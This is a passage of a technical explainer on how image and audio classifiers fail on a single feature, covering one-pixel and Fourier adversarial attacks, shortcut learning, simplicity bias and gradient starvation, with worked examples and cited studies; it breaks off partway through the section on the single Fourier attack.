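# Classifiers that fail on a single feature: images, audio and other modalities

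## What it means for a classifier to fail on a single feature

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "pneumonia". An audio classifier does the same for a recording, labeling the genre of a song, the emotion in a voice, or whether speech came from a human or a machine. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, large formulas whose constants a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match the labels on a set of examples. They can reach high accuracy and still fail because of a single feature. Some image classifiers change their answer when one pixel changes. Others depend on a background, or on a metal tag that one hospital leaves on its X-rays, and fail when it is missing.

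In January 2026, two computer scientists at King's College London extended the observation to sound. *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026) states that audio models, like image classifiers, are "susceptible to failure modes based on a single feature", where a feature is one of roughly 240,000 frequencies in a music clip. The paper opens with a different problem, which is that audio classifiers often rely on spurious correlations and on properties of a recording that have nothing to do with music. Both could loosely be called failures on a single feature, but they are different failures and researchers test for them in different ways. Whether audio classifiers fail like image classifiers therefore depends on which failure is meant.

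### How pictures and sounds become numbers

A classifier takes a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and computes a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score.

For a picture, the numbers are brightness values. A colour pixel holds three of them, for red, green and blue, each usually between 0 and 255. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so a classifier for them takes in 1,024 pixels, or 3,072 numbers.

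The most direct way to represent a sound as a list of numbers is its waveform, the air pressure at the microphone measured thousands of times a second. *If It's Good Enough for You, It's Good Enough for Me* (Kelly and Chockler, 2026) tests genre classifiers on GTZAN, a collection of 1,000 music clips of 30 seconds each. At the paper's rate of 16,000 samples per second, one clip is a list of 480,000 numbers.

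The same clip has a second exact description. Any list of N samples is a sum of pure waves,

xₙ = Σₖ Aₖ cos(2πkn/N + φₖ),

where Aₖ is the strength of wave k and φₖ its phase, meaning the point in its cycle at which it starts. The Fourier coefficient for wave k holds these two numbers. Since each wave takes two numbers, 480,000 samples need only about 240,000 waves, which explains the figure in the genre experiments.

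A spectrogram combines the two descriptions. A program cuts the recording into short frames, measures the strength of each frequency in each frame, and arranges the results in a grid with time on one axis and frequency on the other. Kelly and Chockler used frames of 256 to 1,024 samples, or 16 to 64 milliseconds. Many audio classifiers take a spectrogram as input and process it much as an image classifier processes a picture.

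A claim about "one feature" of a sound has no definite meaning until the description of the sound is specified. Changing one sample of a waveform adds a click at one instant. Changing one Fourier coefficient adds a faint steady tone that runs for all thirty seconds and shifts practically every sample. Changing one frequency in one short frame adds a brief blip. Each of these changes one coordinate, which is one number (or one small group of numbers, like the three colours of a pixel) in a chosen description of the input.

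### Measuring the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gets it wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds in its taxonomy of attacks that the altered input should be similar to the original by some measure of distance. Three measures are common, and a change that is small by one can be large by another. L0 is the number of coordinates that differ, L-infinity is the largest change to any one coordinate, and L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

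Take a grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Turning one black pixel white gives an L0 of 1, an L-infinity of 255 and an L2 of 255. Brightening every pixel by 2 gives an L0 of 1,024, an L-infinity of 2 and an L2 of 64. Most attacks on images have been of the brightening sort, with a tiny adjustment everywhere. An attack that limits the L0 count is a sparse attack, and the extreme case is the one-pixel attack of Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, who looked for the change e that solves

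maximise f_adv(x + e) subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1,

where f_adv is the score of the wrong class that the attacker wants. The count is in pixels, and the chosen pixel may take any colour at all. Geometrically, the attacker may move a long way from the original picture, but only along a few axes. An attacker with an L-infinity limit may move in any direction but has to stay inside a small box.

### Stars, moons and shortcuts

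A classifier can fail without anyone attacking it. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, every star was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. Its performance fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted shape, because it had learned to use position and had learned nothing useful about shape.

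The training data did not rule this out, because at least three rules fit the data equally well: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. In The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a plain-language essay, three of the same researchers point out that position and shape were both valid solutions, so there was no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People have a strong intuition that the task is about shape, but the labels do not contain that intuition. The network's design also matters, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position, could not have taken the position shortcut.

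Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data and fails when conditions change. A cue here is any property of the input that people can name and that predicts the label, such as position, texture or background. Finding a shortcut requires both a matched test, in which the training cue still goes with the label, and a shifted test, in which it does not. Accuracy on the matched test does not show whether a classifier uses shape or position, however large the test set is.

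*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a property that is irrelevant to the intended task, and says that a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Finding a spurious correlation in a dataset therefore does not show that any classifier has learned the shortcut.

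Their running example is a set of bird photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. That link between bird and background exists in nature. Other links come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures and nobody signs the others. Whether a link is spurious depends on the task. If the task were to identify habitats, a classifier should rely on the water rather than the bird.

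### Coordinate sensitivity and cue reliance

In the stars-and-moons pictures, position is a property of many pixels together. Geirhos and colleagues did not test whether changing one pixel would flip their network's answer, and we can't infer this from their result. This is why we keep two terms separate.

A classifier shows coordinate sensitivity on an input when changing one coordinate of that input changes its prediction. The one-pixel attack is an example in images. In audio, Kelly and Chockler found that altering a single frequency was often enough to change the predicted genre of a clip. Both results come from searching each input separately for a change that alters the prediction.

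Cue reliance means that a classifier's accuracy over a whole set of inputs depends on one cue and falls when that cue is removed or reversed. For images, Geirhos and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from the share of patients at that hospital who had it.

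A detector of fake speech can rely on silence. In one widely used dataset, genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the start and end than synthetic ones, probably because speech synthesisers usually produce none. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2021) trained a detector on untrimmed recordings, then trimmed the silence from the test recordings only. The detector's equal error rate rose from 7.35% to 35.32%. This is the error rate at the setting where the detector wrongly accepts fakes as often as it wrongly rejects genuine speech, and guessing gives 50%. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) found rises of 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points from the same manipulation with newer speech models. The duration of the silence should not matter, but trimming also removes the faint room and microphone noise within it, which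 Müller and colleagues grant can be legitimate evidence of a real recording.

A classifier can have either failure without the other. Suppose a cow detector averages the green values of 1,000 background pixels and answers "cow" when the average exceeds 120. It relies entirely on grass, but an attacker who moves one of those pixels across its full range of 255 shifts the average by only about a quarter of a unit, which changes the answer only for pictures that were already borderline. Suppose another detector judges shape correctly but also gives an enormous weight to one pixel that hardly varies in ordinary photographs. It still recognizes cows that aren't on grass, but an attacker who finds the pixel can fool it every time.

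Real networks are messier, but they too can become more robust to small perturbations while becoming less robust to changes of background. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) examined twenty image classifiers that had gone through adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels so that the model learns to withstand small perturbations. One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which 95% of the training pictures pair the bird with the expected background. When that pairing was broken, all ten models trained against L2 attacks and six of the ten trained against L-infinity attacks lost more accuracy than ordinary models, so adversarial training had tended to make the classifiers rely more on the background.

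The researchers' explanation is that an attacker with a fixed L2 budget can use all of it on the bird's genuine features if the model relies only on those, but must split it if the model also uses the background. This argument is weaker for L-infinity, where changing more coordinates doesn't use more of the budget, and the weaker L-infinity results are consistent with that.

They also ran the experiment in the other direction, adding a spurious cue to CIFAR-10 pictures in the form of a slight red or green tint that correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the harder the trained model was to fool with small adversarial perturbations, as long as the test pictures kept the tint.

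Adversarial training can also reduce dependence on a spurious feature. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) used synthetic data in which they could set how strongly the spurious feature followed the label and how easy each feature was to learn. Training on L-infinity perturbations reduced dependence on the spurious feature when the bias was moderate, and even when it was severe if the genuine feature was easier to learn. None of these experiments changed one coordinate at a time, so they provide only indirect evidence about coordinate sensitivity. They do show that a classifier can resist small changes without using the right evidence.

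The two failures can also coincide. Geirhos and colleagues mention decision rules that depend only on a single predictive pixel, which is then both a coordinate and a cue. An attacker can create something similar by adding training pictures that carry a small coloured patch and a false label. Steinmann and colleagues treat this technique, known as a backdoor attack, as a deliberately planted spurious correlation. Geirhos and colleagues also suggest that adversarial examples in general are at least partly a product of shortcut learning, because the tiny changes alter patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people cannot see. They may be right about the cause, but a successful pixel search is still not evidence about backgrounds, and a silence test is not evidence about single frequencies.

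### Three senses of transfer

If image classifiers have one of these failures, the claim that it "transfers" to audio could mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is recurrence, meaning that the same kind of failure appears in both modalities (kinds of input, such as images, audio, text or video). To establish it, researchers have to run the same kind of test on each. This is fairly simple for cue reliance. *SpurAudio* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that learn new sound classes from a handful of examples, mixes foreground sounds with chosen background sounds, much as Waterbirds pastes birds onto scenery, and a harder set of pairings lowers accuracy. A drop on both benchmarks counts as recurrence, although the sizes of the drops are hard to compare because there is no known way to match the strength of a background sound to that of a background image.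 For coordinate sensitivity, it is debatable whether changing one pixel and changing one Fourier coefficient are the same kind of test, since a pixel is one of about a thousand in a CIFAR-10 picture and affects one spot, while a Fourier coefficient is one of 240,000 and affects the whole audio clip.

An attack method is portable if its search procedure also works on audio after someone replaces pixels with samples or frequencies and changes nothing else. Evidence of portability would be success on both images and audio, at a rate clearly above that of random changes of the same size. NIST notes that images have continuous values, so an attacker can compute the direction in which a small change does most harm, while text consists of discrete words and an altered sentence still has to make sense. These differences alone can make a method fail on text, even if the text classifier is fragile.

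Crossing is the strongest claim, that a single perturbation computed on pictures also causes errors on sounds. This makes sense only if there is a fixed way to carry a pixel change over to audio, such as treating a spectrogram as a picture or using a model that maps pictures and sounds into a shared internal space. An experimenter would have to compute the perturbation from images alone, apply it to audio without further tuning, and show that it changes more labels than random perturbations of equal size. Attacking the picture and soundtrack of a video at the same time would not count, because the attacker computes a separate perturbation for each.

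Security researchers usually mean something different by transferability. In NIST's account, an attacker builds a substitute model, computes adversarial examples on it, and uses them against a target model that does the same job and takes the same kind of input. Kelly and Chockler studied a related question in audio, without any attack. They reduced each clip to a minimal set of frequencies that still produced the original label on one model, then tested whether other models gave the reduced clip the same label. For music genre, the other models did so about 26% of the time. One explanation NIST reports for this sort of transfer is that models trained for the same task have overlapping boundaries between classes. A genre classifier and a bird classifier share neither a task nor an input space, so even a high rate of transfer between genre classifiers would give no reason to expect transfer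 between a genre classifier and a bird classifier.

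## Theory: why training can settle on one feature

The stars-and-moons network learned position although shape predicted the label equally well, so the preference must have come from the network's design or its training. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which starts with small random weights (the constants in the network's formula). Each step computes a loss that measures how wrong the outputs are, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Training repeats this step thousands of times. Several groups have tried to explain why this so often produces a classifier that depends on one cue when others would have worked.

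### Simplicity bias

Gradient descent tends to find simple functions, a tendency called simplicity bias. Researchers first used it to explain why large networks usually do well on new data even though they can memorise random labels. Perhaps training favours simple rules and simple rules tend to generalise. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argued that the same tendency makes networks fragile, and they built datasets in which "simple" has an exact meaning.

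Each example in one of these datasets has fifty features, any one of which determines the label. For the simple feature, positive examples have values between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. For each of the other 49, the two classes alternate across five bands, so a classifier has to switch its answer four times. To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link with the label and changes nothing else. They scored the networks by AUC, which measures how well the outputs rank one class above the other, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

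Shuffling the simple feature reduced the AUC from 1.00 to about 0.50, while shuffling all 49 others at once left it at 1.00. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy, so the banded features were not too hard for them to learn.

The image version places a handwritten digit, which is easy to classify, above a harder CIFAR-10 photograph. One class always pairs a zero with a car, and the other always pairs a one with a truck. Shah and colleagues trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these pairs. Randomising the digit lowered the AUC from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.54, depending on the network and the choice of digits and objects. Randomising the photograph did not change the AUC, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs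 alone.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less predictive than the others. In another synthetic dataset, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each banded feature could give 100%. Fully connected networks reached about 95% test accuracy, which fell to 50% when the simple feature was shuffled.

Shah and colleagues also rotated their synthetic data at random before training, which spreads each feature over all fifty input numbers, so the networks were relying on a cue rather than on one coordinate. A network that relies on the digit and ignores the photograph is only as hard to fool as its reading of the digit. When the researchers computed universal perturbations, which are single small changes that cause errors when added to any input, 99.3% of the perturbation for the joined pictures was on the digit.

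They proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, on data with one simple feature, one three-band feature and many pure-noise inputs. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general definition of the bias for the same kind of network.

### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias is a description of where training ends up. Gradient starvation is a proposed mechanism, and it follows from the shape of the usual loss function. Take a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a network that outputs a score s and predicts the class with the same sign. The cross-entropy loss on one example is

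log(1 + e^(−ys)),

and the size of that example's influence on the next step is 1/(1 + e^(ys)). Before training the score is about zero, so every example has an influence of 0.5. Suppose the network quickly learns one feature, and this feature alone brings ys to 5 on most examples. The influence of each of those examples is now 0.007, some seventy times smaller than at the start. But the same examples were also the network's only source of information about the slower features. The weights for those features almost stop moving while they are still close to their starting values.

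*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the case where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined it formally in *Gradient Starvation* (2020): feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger reduces the fully trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens with two classes and two features of unequal strength that overlap in the training examples, assuming a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights.

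In a small demonstration of this effect, the researchers trained a network on two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that followed both. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that passed very close to the data. The boundary stayed nearly straight even with longer training.

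If shrinking gradients are the cause, stopping the scores from growing should help. Pezeshki and colleagues added a penalty on large scores and tested it on coloured digits, where colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. The ceiling was 75% because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The penalised network had still learned colour, since its accuracy on blank coloured images was as bad as the ordinary network's. But it had also learned the shapes, and its response to colour was no longer strong enough to outweigh its response to shape. The 68.4% figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test condition to tune the penalty, as they acknowledge.

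### Predictivity and availability

Neither account gives a general rule for which feature a network learns first. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of features that earlier work had often mixed together. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training set, and availability is how easily the network can extract the feature from the input.

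In their experiments, each example had a core feature, which was right 90% of the time, and a shortcut feature, which was right at most that often. They could make the shortcut more available by amplifying it, or make the core less available by adding layers of distortion that the network had to undo. Some use of the shortcut is legitimate because two imperfect features together can be better than one, so they measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the statistically optimal classifier did.

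When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they did so even when it was less predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias toward the more available feature. Linear models had very little, but adding one hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, was enough to produce it.

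For images, Hermann and colleagues used size as a stand-in for availability. They drew a circle and a square on each picture and encoded one feature in the colour of each shape. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. This may partly explain why classifiers use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a photograph than the object does. On Waterbirds, the bird pictures with planted backgrounds, removing patches of background or draining its colour made the networks better at recognising birds in the wrong setting.

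In their mathematical account, a ReLU network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is a number that rises with its predictivity. A large enough scale can therefore make up for poor predictivity. The proof establishes the direction of the bias but not its size. The sensitivities to the two features first differ at the ninth derivative, so it would be hard to infer how strongly a real network should prefer one feature.

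### Two cues in a linear model

The linear model s = w_A·x_A + w_B·x_B illustrates the effect of scale. Its weights start at zero and are trained with the cross-entropy loss. Cue A has size 10, and its sign agrees with the label 95% of the time. Cue B has size 1, and its sign always agrees with the label.

At the start every example has the same influence, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to the average of y times its input. This average is 10 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 9 for A and 1 for B, so the weights are now in the ratio 9 to 1. The score multiplies each weight by its input, and A's input is ten times larger than B's, so when both cues agree, A contributes 90 times as much to the score as B.

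When A reverses, the same units give −90 + 1 = −89, so the classifier is wrong even though a perfect cue is available. It scores 95% on a matched test, where A is still right 95% of the time, and 5% on a shifted test, where A is wrong 95% of the time.

With a step size of 0.01 and the gradient averaged over all examples, training then goes roughly as follows.

| Steps | A's contribution | B's contribution | Matched test | Shifted test |
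|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 95% | 5% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 95% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 100% | 100% |

A's contribution rises quickly and levels off just below 2.9, the logarithm of 19, which is the right level of confidence for a cue with 19-to-1 odds. By then the gradient on B has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.09. This is gradient starvation on a small scale, and it slows B without stopping it. B overtakes A after about 2,400 steps, and from then on the classifier is right whether or not A reverses. Accuracy on the matched test would not have shown this progress during the first 2,400 steps.

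In the long run the model relies almost entirely on B. When a straight line can separate the classes, gradient descent on this loss moves towards the maximum-margin solution, meaning the smallest weights for which ys is at least 1 on every example. Here that requires 10w_A + w_B ≥ 1 and −10w_A + w_B ≥ 1, and the smallest such weights are w_A = 0 and w_B = 1. The second condition comes from the 5% of examples where A is wrong. If A had always agreed with the label in training, the contributions of A and B would have stayed at 100 to 1.

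Training for longer does not solve the problem with realistic data, because real inputs contain a lot besides the two cues. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied almost the same model, with a shortcut of size 10 that was right 90% of the time and a stable cue of size 1 that was always right. They added 298 inputs of random noise and trained on 1,000 examples. After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly but still did worse than chance when the shortcut reversed.

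The model can deal with the exceptions, the hundred or so examples where the shortcut is wrong, by memorising each one's random noise pattern instead of learning the stable cue. Multiplying a pattern of 298 random numbers by itself, number by number, and adding up the results gives about 298, whereas doing the same with two different examples' patterns gives about zero, give or take 17. Memorising one exception therefore barely changes the model's output on other examples. Puli and colleagues proved that if the exceptions are few, the noise inputs many and the shortcut large enough, the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the stable cue. The model in their experiment had fewer weights than training examples, so this can happen without an oversized network.

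They concluded that the preference for large margins was at fault, and showed that a loss which pushes all examples towards the same margin reduces shortcut learning. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that this cannot be the whole explanation. They analysed linear networks trained with squared error on clustered data, where most examples belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, a cluster with centre at distance m from the origin, a share π of the examples and a spread σ² (the same for all clusters) contributes a score of

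πm² / (σ² + πm²)

at its centre. With no spread this is 1 for every cluster, whatever its share. With m = 1 and σ² = 0.25, a cluster with 45% of the examples contributes 0.64 and one with 5% contributes 0.17. The imbalance remains after training has converged.

Hermann and colleagues found that linear models are nearly unbiased, but their proof assumes very tight clusters. Linear models can also prefer a shortcut if training stops early, if there is noise to memorise, or if the examples in a cluster vary as much as real pictures and sounds do.

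### How general the bias is

Simplicity bias in neural networks depends partly on the training procedure. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam, a popular variant that rescales the step for each weight separately. They proved that on one kind of clustered data, gradient descent learns a straight boundary that uses one feature, while a simplified Adam learns a bent boundary that uses two. Adam also did better than SGD on image and text datasets with spurious cues.

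Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on the joined digit-and-object pictures, but with a digit that agreed with the label only 95% of the time. On the combination of digit and object that each network classified least accurately, accuracy was 0.8% with SGD and 14.2% with Adam, so both networks still relied on the digit. Shah and colleagues had found no improvement from Adam on their own synthetic data. In Vasudeva and colleagues' synthetic data, the best possible classifier needs both features, which may explain the difference.

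The same experiment complicates the starvation explanation. Refitting only the trained network's last layer on balanced data raised accuracy on the hardest combination to 71% for SGD and 85% for Adam. The networks had therefore learned a good deal about cars and trucks but made almost no use of it in their original predictions.

The activation function, the simple nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input, also affects which features a network learns. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for activation functions suited to particular datasets. With ReLU, a network trained on digit-and-object collages ignored the objects completely. With a learned activation function, it could be steered towards either the digits or the objects, although with enough training it drifted back to the digits. They take this as evidence that the simplicity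 bias comes from the architecture and is not an unavoidable effect of gradient descent.

Teney and colleagues also tested when the bias is useful. On ordinary image classification, they found functions very close to the ones already in use, and accuracy hardly changed. On tabular data and regression tasks, where a small change in the input can change the answer a lot, functions that favoured more complex solutions did clearly better. They suggest that researchers arrived at today's designs by trial and error, largely on image tasks. If so, the same degree of simplicity may not suit sound.

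The amount of training data also affects which feature a classifier settles on. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state a rule plus the number needed to correct its mistakes on the training examples. Suppose a rule based on shape takes 900 more bits to state than a rule based on colour, but saves 0.3 bits of correction per example. Colour gives the shorter description up to 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples, and shape does after that.

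On this account, more data can make a classifier less reliable. A third rule may be more complex than shape but predict the training labels even better, for instance by memorising which watermark each source puts on its pictures. With enough examples, the network switches from shape, which is reliable, to the watermarks, which are not. Simplicity bias protects the classifier at intermediate dataset sizes, which are large enough for it to learn shape but too small for it to learn the watermarks. Marty and colleagues tested this on digits with planted colours and watermarks. The dataset sizes at which the networks changed cue had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes. The theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features and that the learner switches abruptly, whereas the real networks changed gradually.

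### What follows for audio

None of the core assumptions is specific to images. Shah and colleagues' bands, Puli and colleagues' cues and the features in the starvation theorem are numbers or directions in a list of numbers, and the list could equally describe a sound. The researchers use images only to test or illustrate the theory. An audio classifier trained by gradient descent should therefore also come to rely on a cue that is highly available and nearly always right in the training data, and should lose accuracy when someone removes or reverses that cue. The fake-speech detector that relied on silence fits this prediction well.

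But it is too easy to call silence "available" once we know the detector uses it. To predict this, we would need to measure availability beforehand, and the theory gives no way to do that for sound. Hermann and colleagues could use a shape's area in images, but they left other domains to future work. The obvious audio equivalents of area give conflicting results. A steady hum takes up far more of a waveform than a click does, but in a spectrogram the hum fills only a row or so and the click a column or two.

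Silence in a waveform is a run of numbers close to zero, which add almost nothing to the gradient of a linear model. In a spectrogram on a logarithmic scale, the same silence is a block of large negative numbers, which a linear model could pick up in its first few steps. Rescaling a cue also changes how quickly the model learns it. Dividing cue A by 10 in the worked example gives first-step contributions of 0.9 for A and 1 for B, so the classifier follows B from the beginning. Many audio systems rescale their inputs before training, and this seemingly routine step may determine which cue the network learns.

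The theory also explains less about single frequencies than about cues, since a cue such as silence or background noise is usually spread over many Fourier coefficients. Convolutional networks may be sensitive to particular Fourier directions because of how their filters work. Researchers have mostly found out whether one frequency can change a prediction by searching for such a frequency.

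## Search experiments on images: changing one pixel or one frequency

In a search experiment, researchers take a trained classifier and a picture, and look for a small change to the picture that changes the label. Finding one proves that such a change exists for that picture, but failing to find one proves much less, because a better search might have succeeded. The one-pixel attack looks for a change of any size to one pixel that changes the label, while the single Fourier attack looks for a wave that does so by changing every pixel a little.

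### The one-pixel attack

There are about 17 billion ways to change one pixel in a CIFAR-10 image, since each pixel can take about 16.8 million colours. Su and colleagues could not try them all, so they used differential evolution, a search method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and improves it by recombining them.

Each candidate is a list of five numbers: the two coordinates of the pixel and its new red, green and blue values. The search starts with 400 random candidates. In every round, the program makes one new candidate for each existing one by picking three candidates a, b and c at random and computing

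a + 0.5(b − c).

(The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets but calls this the usual formula, which has a minus.) If a is (10, 12, 200, 30, 40), b is (14, 12, 220, 90, 40) and c is (10, 20, 180, 50, 80), the new candidate is (12, 8, 220, 50, 20). The program makes that change to the picture, reads the classifier's probabilities, and keeps the new candidate only if it does better than the one it would replace. Doing better means a higher probability for the attacker's chosen wrong class in a targeted attack, and can mean a lower probability for the right class in an untargeted one. As the candidates gather around promising pixels and colours, the differences b − c shrink and the search takes smaller steps.

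The search runs for at most 100 rounds, or about 40,000 queries to the classifier. It needs only the class probabilities, so an attacker can use it without knowing the network's weights. Successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 networks changed each of the pixel's colour values by 123 to 145 units on average, out of a possible 255.

| Test pictures | Network | Attack success | Confidence in the wrong class |
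|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | All-convolutional | 68.7% | 79.4% |
| | Network in Network | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| | VGG16 | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, original | All-convolutional | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| | Network in Network | 35.2% | 60.1% |
| | VGG16 | 31.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 16.0% | 22.9% |

### Why the success rates differ

The attack's success rates are 32 to 46 percentage points higher on the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10 than on the original. The Kaggle version, from a public competition, includes rotated, blurred and clipped pictures, and some with a few bad pixels. Su and colleagues suggest that the attack is harder on the original pictures because the networks classify them more accurately and confidently.

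Su and colleagues also selected the pictures differently. On the original version they attacked only pictures that the network classified correctly, whereas on the Kaggle version they attacked all of them and treated the network's prediction as the true label. Misclassified pictures are often borderline and easy to flip, but they made up only 12 to 15% of the Kaggle pictures, so they cannot account for most of the gap. Even if the attack had flipped all of them, and the rest at the rates found on the original version, the totals would have been 33 to 43%. The altered pictures probably explain much of the remainder, although Su and colleagues also modified two of the three networks slightly between the experiments.

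A difference in scoring had little effect on the results. An attack on a Kaggle picture counted as successful if any of nine targeted searches, one for each wrong class, succeeded. Scoring the original pictures this way gave success rates of 22.7 to 32.0%, close to the rates from a single untargeted search.

For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, Su and colleagues resized 150 pictures to 227 by 227 pixels. Each picture had 51,529 pixels, about fifty times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but they kept the search effort the same. With about 40,000 queries, the program could not have tried even one colour at every pixel, so the 16% rate is weak evidence that larger pictures are safer. Confidence was low because the search only lowered the probability of the right class, without raising that of any particular alternative.

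Su and colleagues compared their method with a baseline that changed random pixels to random colours. The random changes fooled the all-convolutional network on 49.7% of the Kaggle pictures, Network in Network on 41.7% and VGG16 on 15.6%. Su and colleagues give two incompatible figures for the number of attempts behind these rates, 100 tries per picture and 80,000 evaluations. If it was 100 tries, harmful pixels must have been very common in many of the pictures, and their search method was essential only for VGG16.

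### Does the classifier rely on the pixel?

A successful attack shows that changing one pixel can change the classifier's prediction, but not that the classifier normally relies on that pixel. Testing for reliance would mean replacing the same pixel with an ordinary value in every test picture, whereas the attack uses an extreme colour and chooses a different pixel each time.

*Understanding the One-pixel Attack* (Vargas and Su, 2019), a follow-up study, suggests that the particular pixel matters less than its neighbourhood. Vargas and Su ran the attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and counted successes only on those that the network had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 59% with LeNet, a small early convolutional network, and on 33% with a ResNet, a much deeper one. For each success, they applied the same colour change to a different pixel of the same picture. At a random position,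 the change worked 4.9% of the time for LeNet and 3.1% for the ResNet. At one of the eight neighbouring pixels, it worked 33.1% of the time for LeNet and 31.3% for the ResNet.

Changing a neighbouring pixel instead can still make the classifier get the answer wrong, even though the original pixel is intact. This suggests that the classifier did not depend on what the original pixel showed. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak spot is a receptive field, the patch of the image that feeds into one unit of the network. Neighbouring pixels share most of their receptive fields, so a bright dot in either place can have a similar effect.

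They also traced how the change spreads through the ResNet. In successful attacks, the disturbance grew from one spot, and in one example it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer. But some unsuccessful changes spread just as strongly. One lowered the network's confidence from 99% to 52%, and another only from 100% to 99%. A large internal disturbance is evidently not enough to change the network's answer, and the study did not find what distinguishes the changes that succeed.

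### The single Fourier attack

The single Fourier attack uses a picture's other description, as a sum of waves. A wave in a picture is a pattern of stripes with a certain spacing and direction. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed adding one such pattern to every picture. For a picture of N by N pixels, the attacker picks two whole numbers u and v, which set the spacing and direction, and adds

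δ cos(2π(um + vn)/N + π/4)

to each colour of the pixel in row m and column n, where δ is the largest change allowed. Any value outside the valid range is then cut back to the limit. Tsuzuku and Sato write the same pattern with complex numbers, as a wave plus its mirror image, which makes the imaginary parts cancel.

Their reason for expecting this to work comes from the structure of convolutional networks. Take a row of numbers xₙ and a filter that computes

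yₙ = −xₙ₋₁ + 2xₙ − xₙ₊₁

at every position, wrapping around at the ends. If the input is the wave cos(ωn), the two outer terms add up to −2 cos(ω) cos(ωn), so the output is

(2 − 2cos ω) cos(ωn).

The filter's output is the same wave multiplied by a constant, called the gain. The gain is 0 for a flat input, 2 for a wave that repeats every four positions, and 4 for one that switches sign at every position. Other filters may also shift the wave sideways, but they cannot change its frequency.

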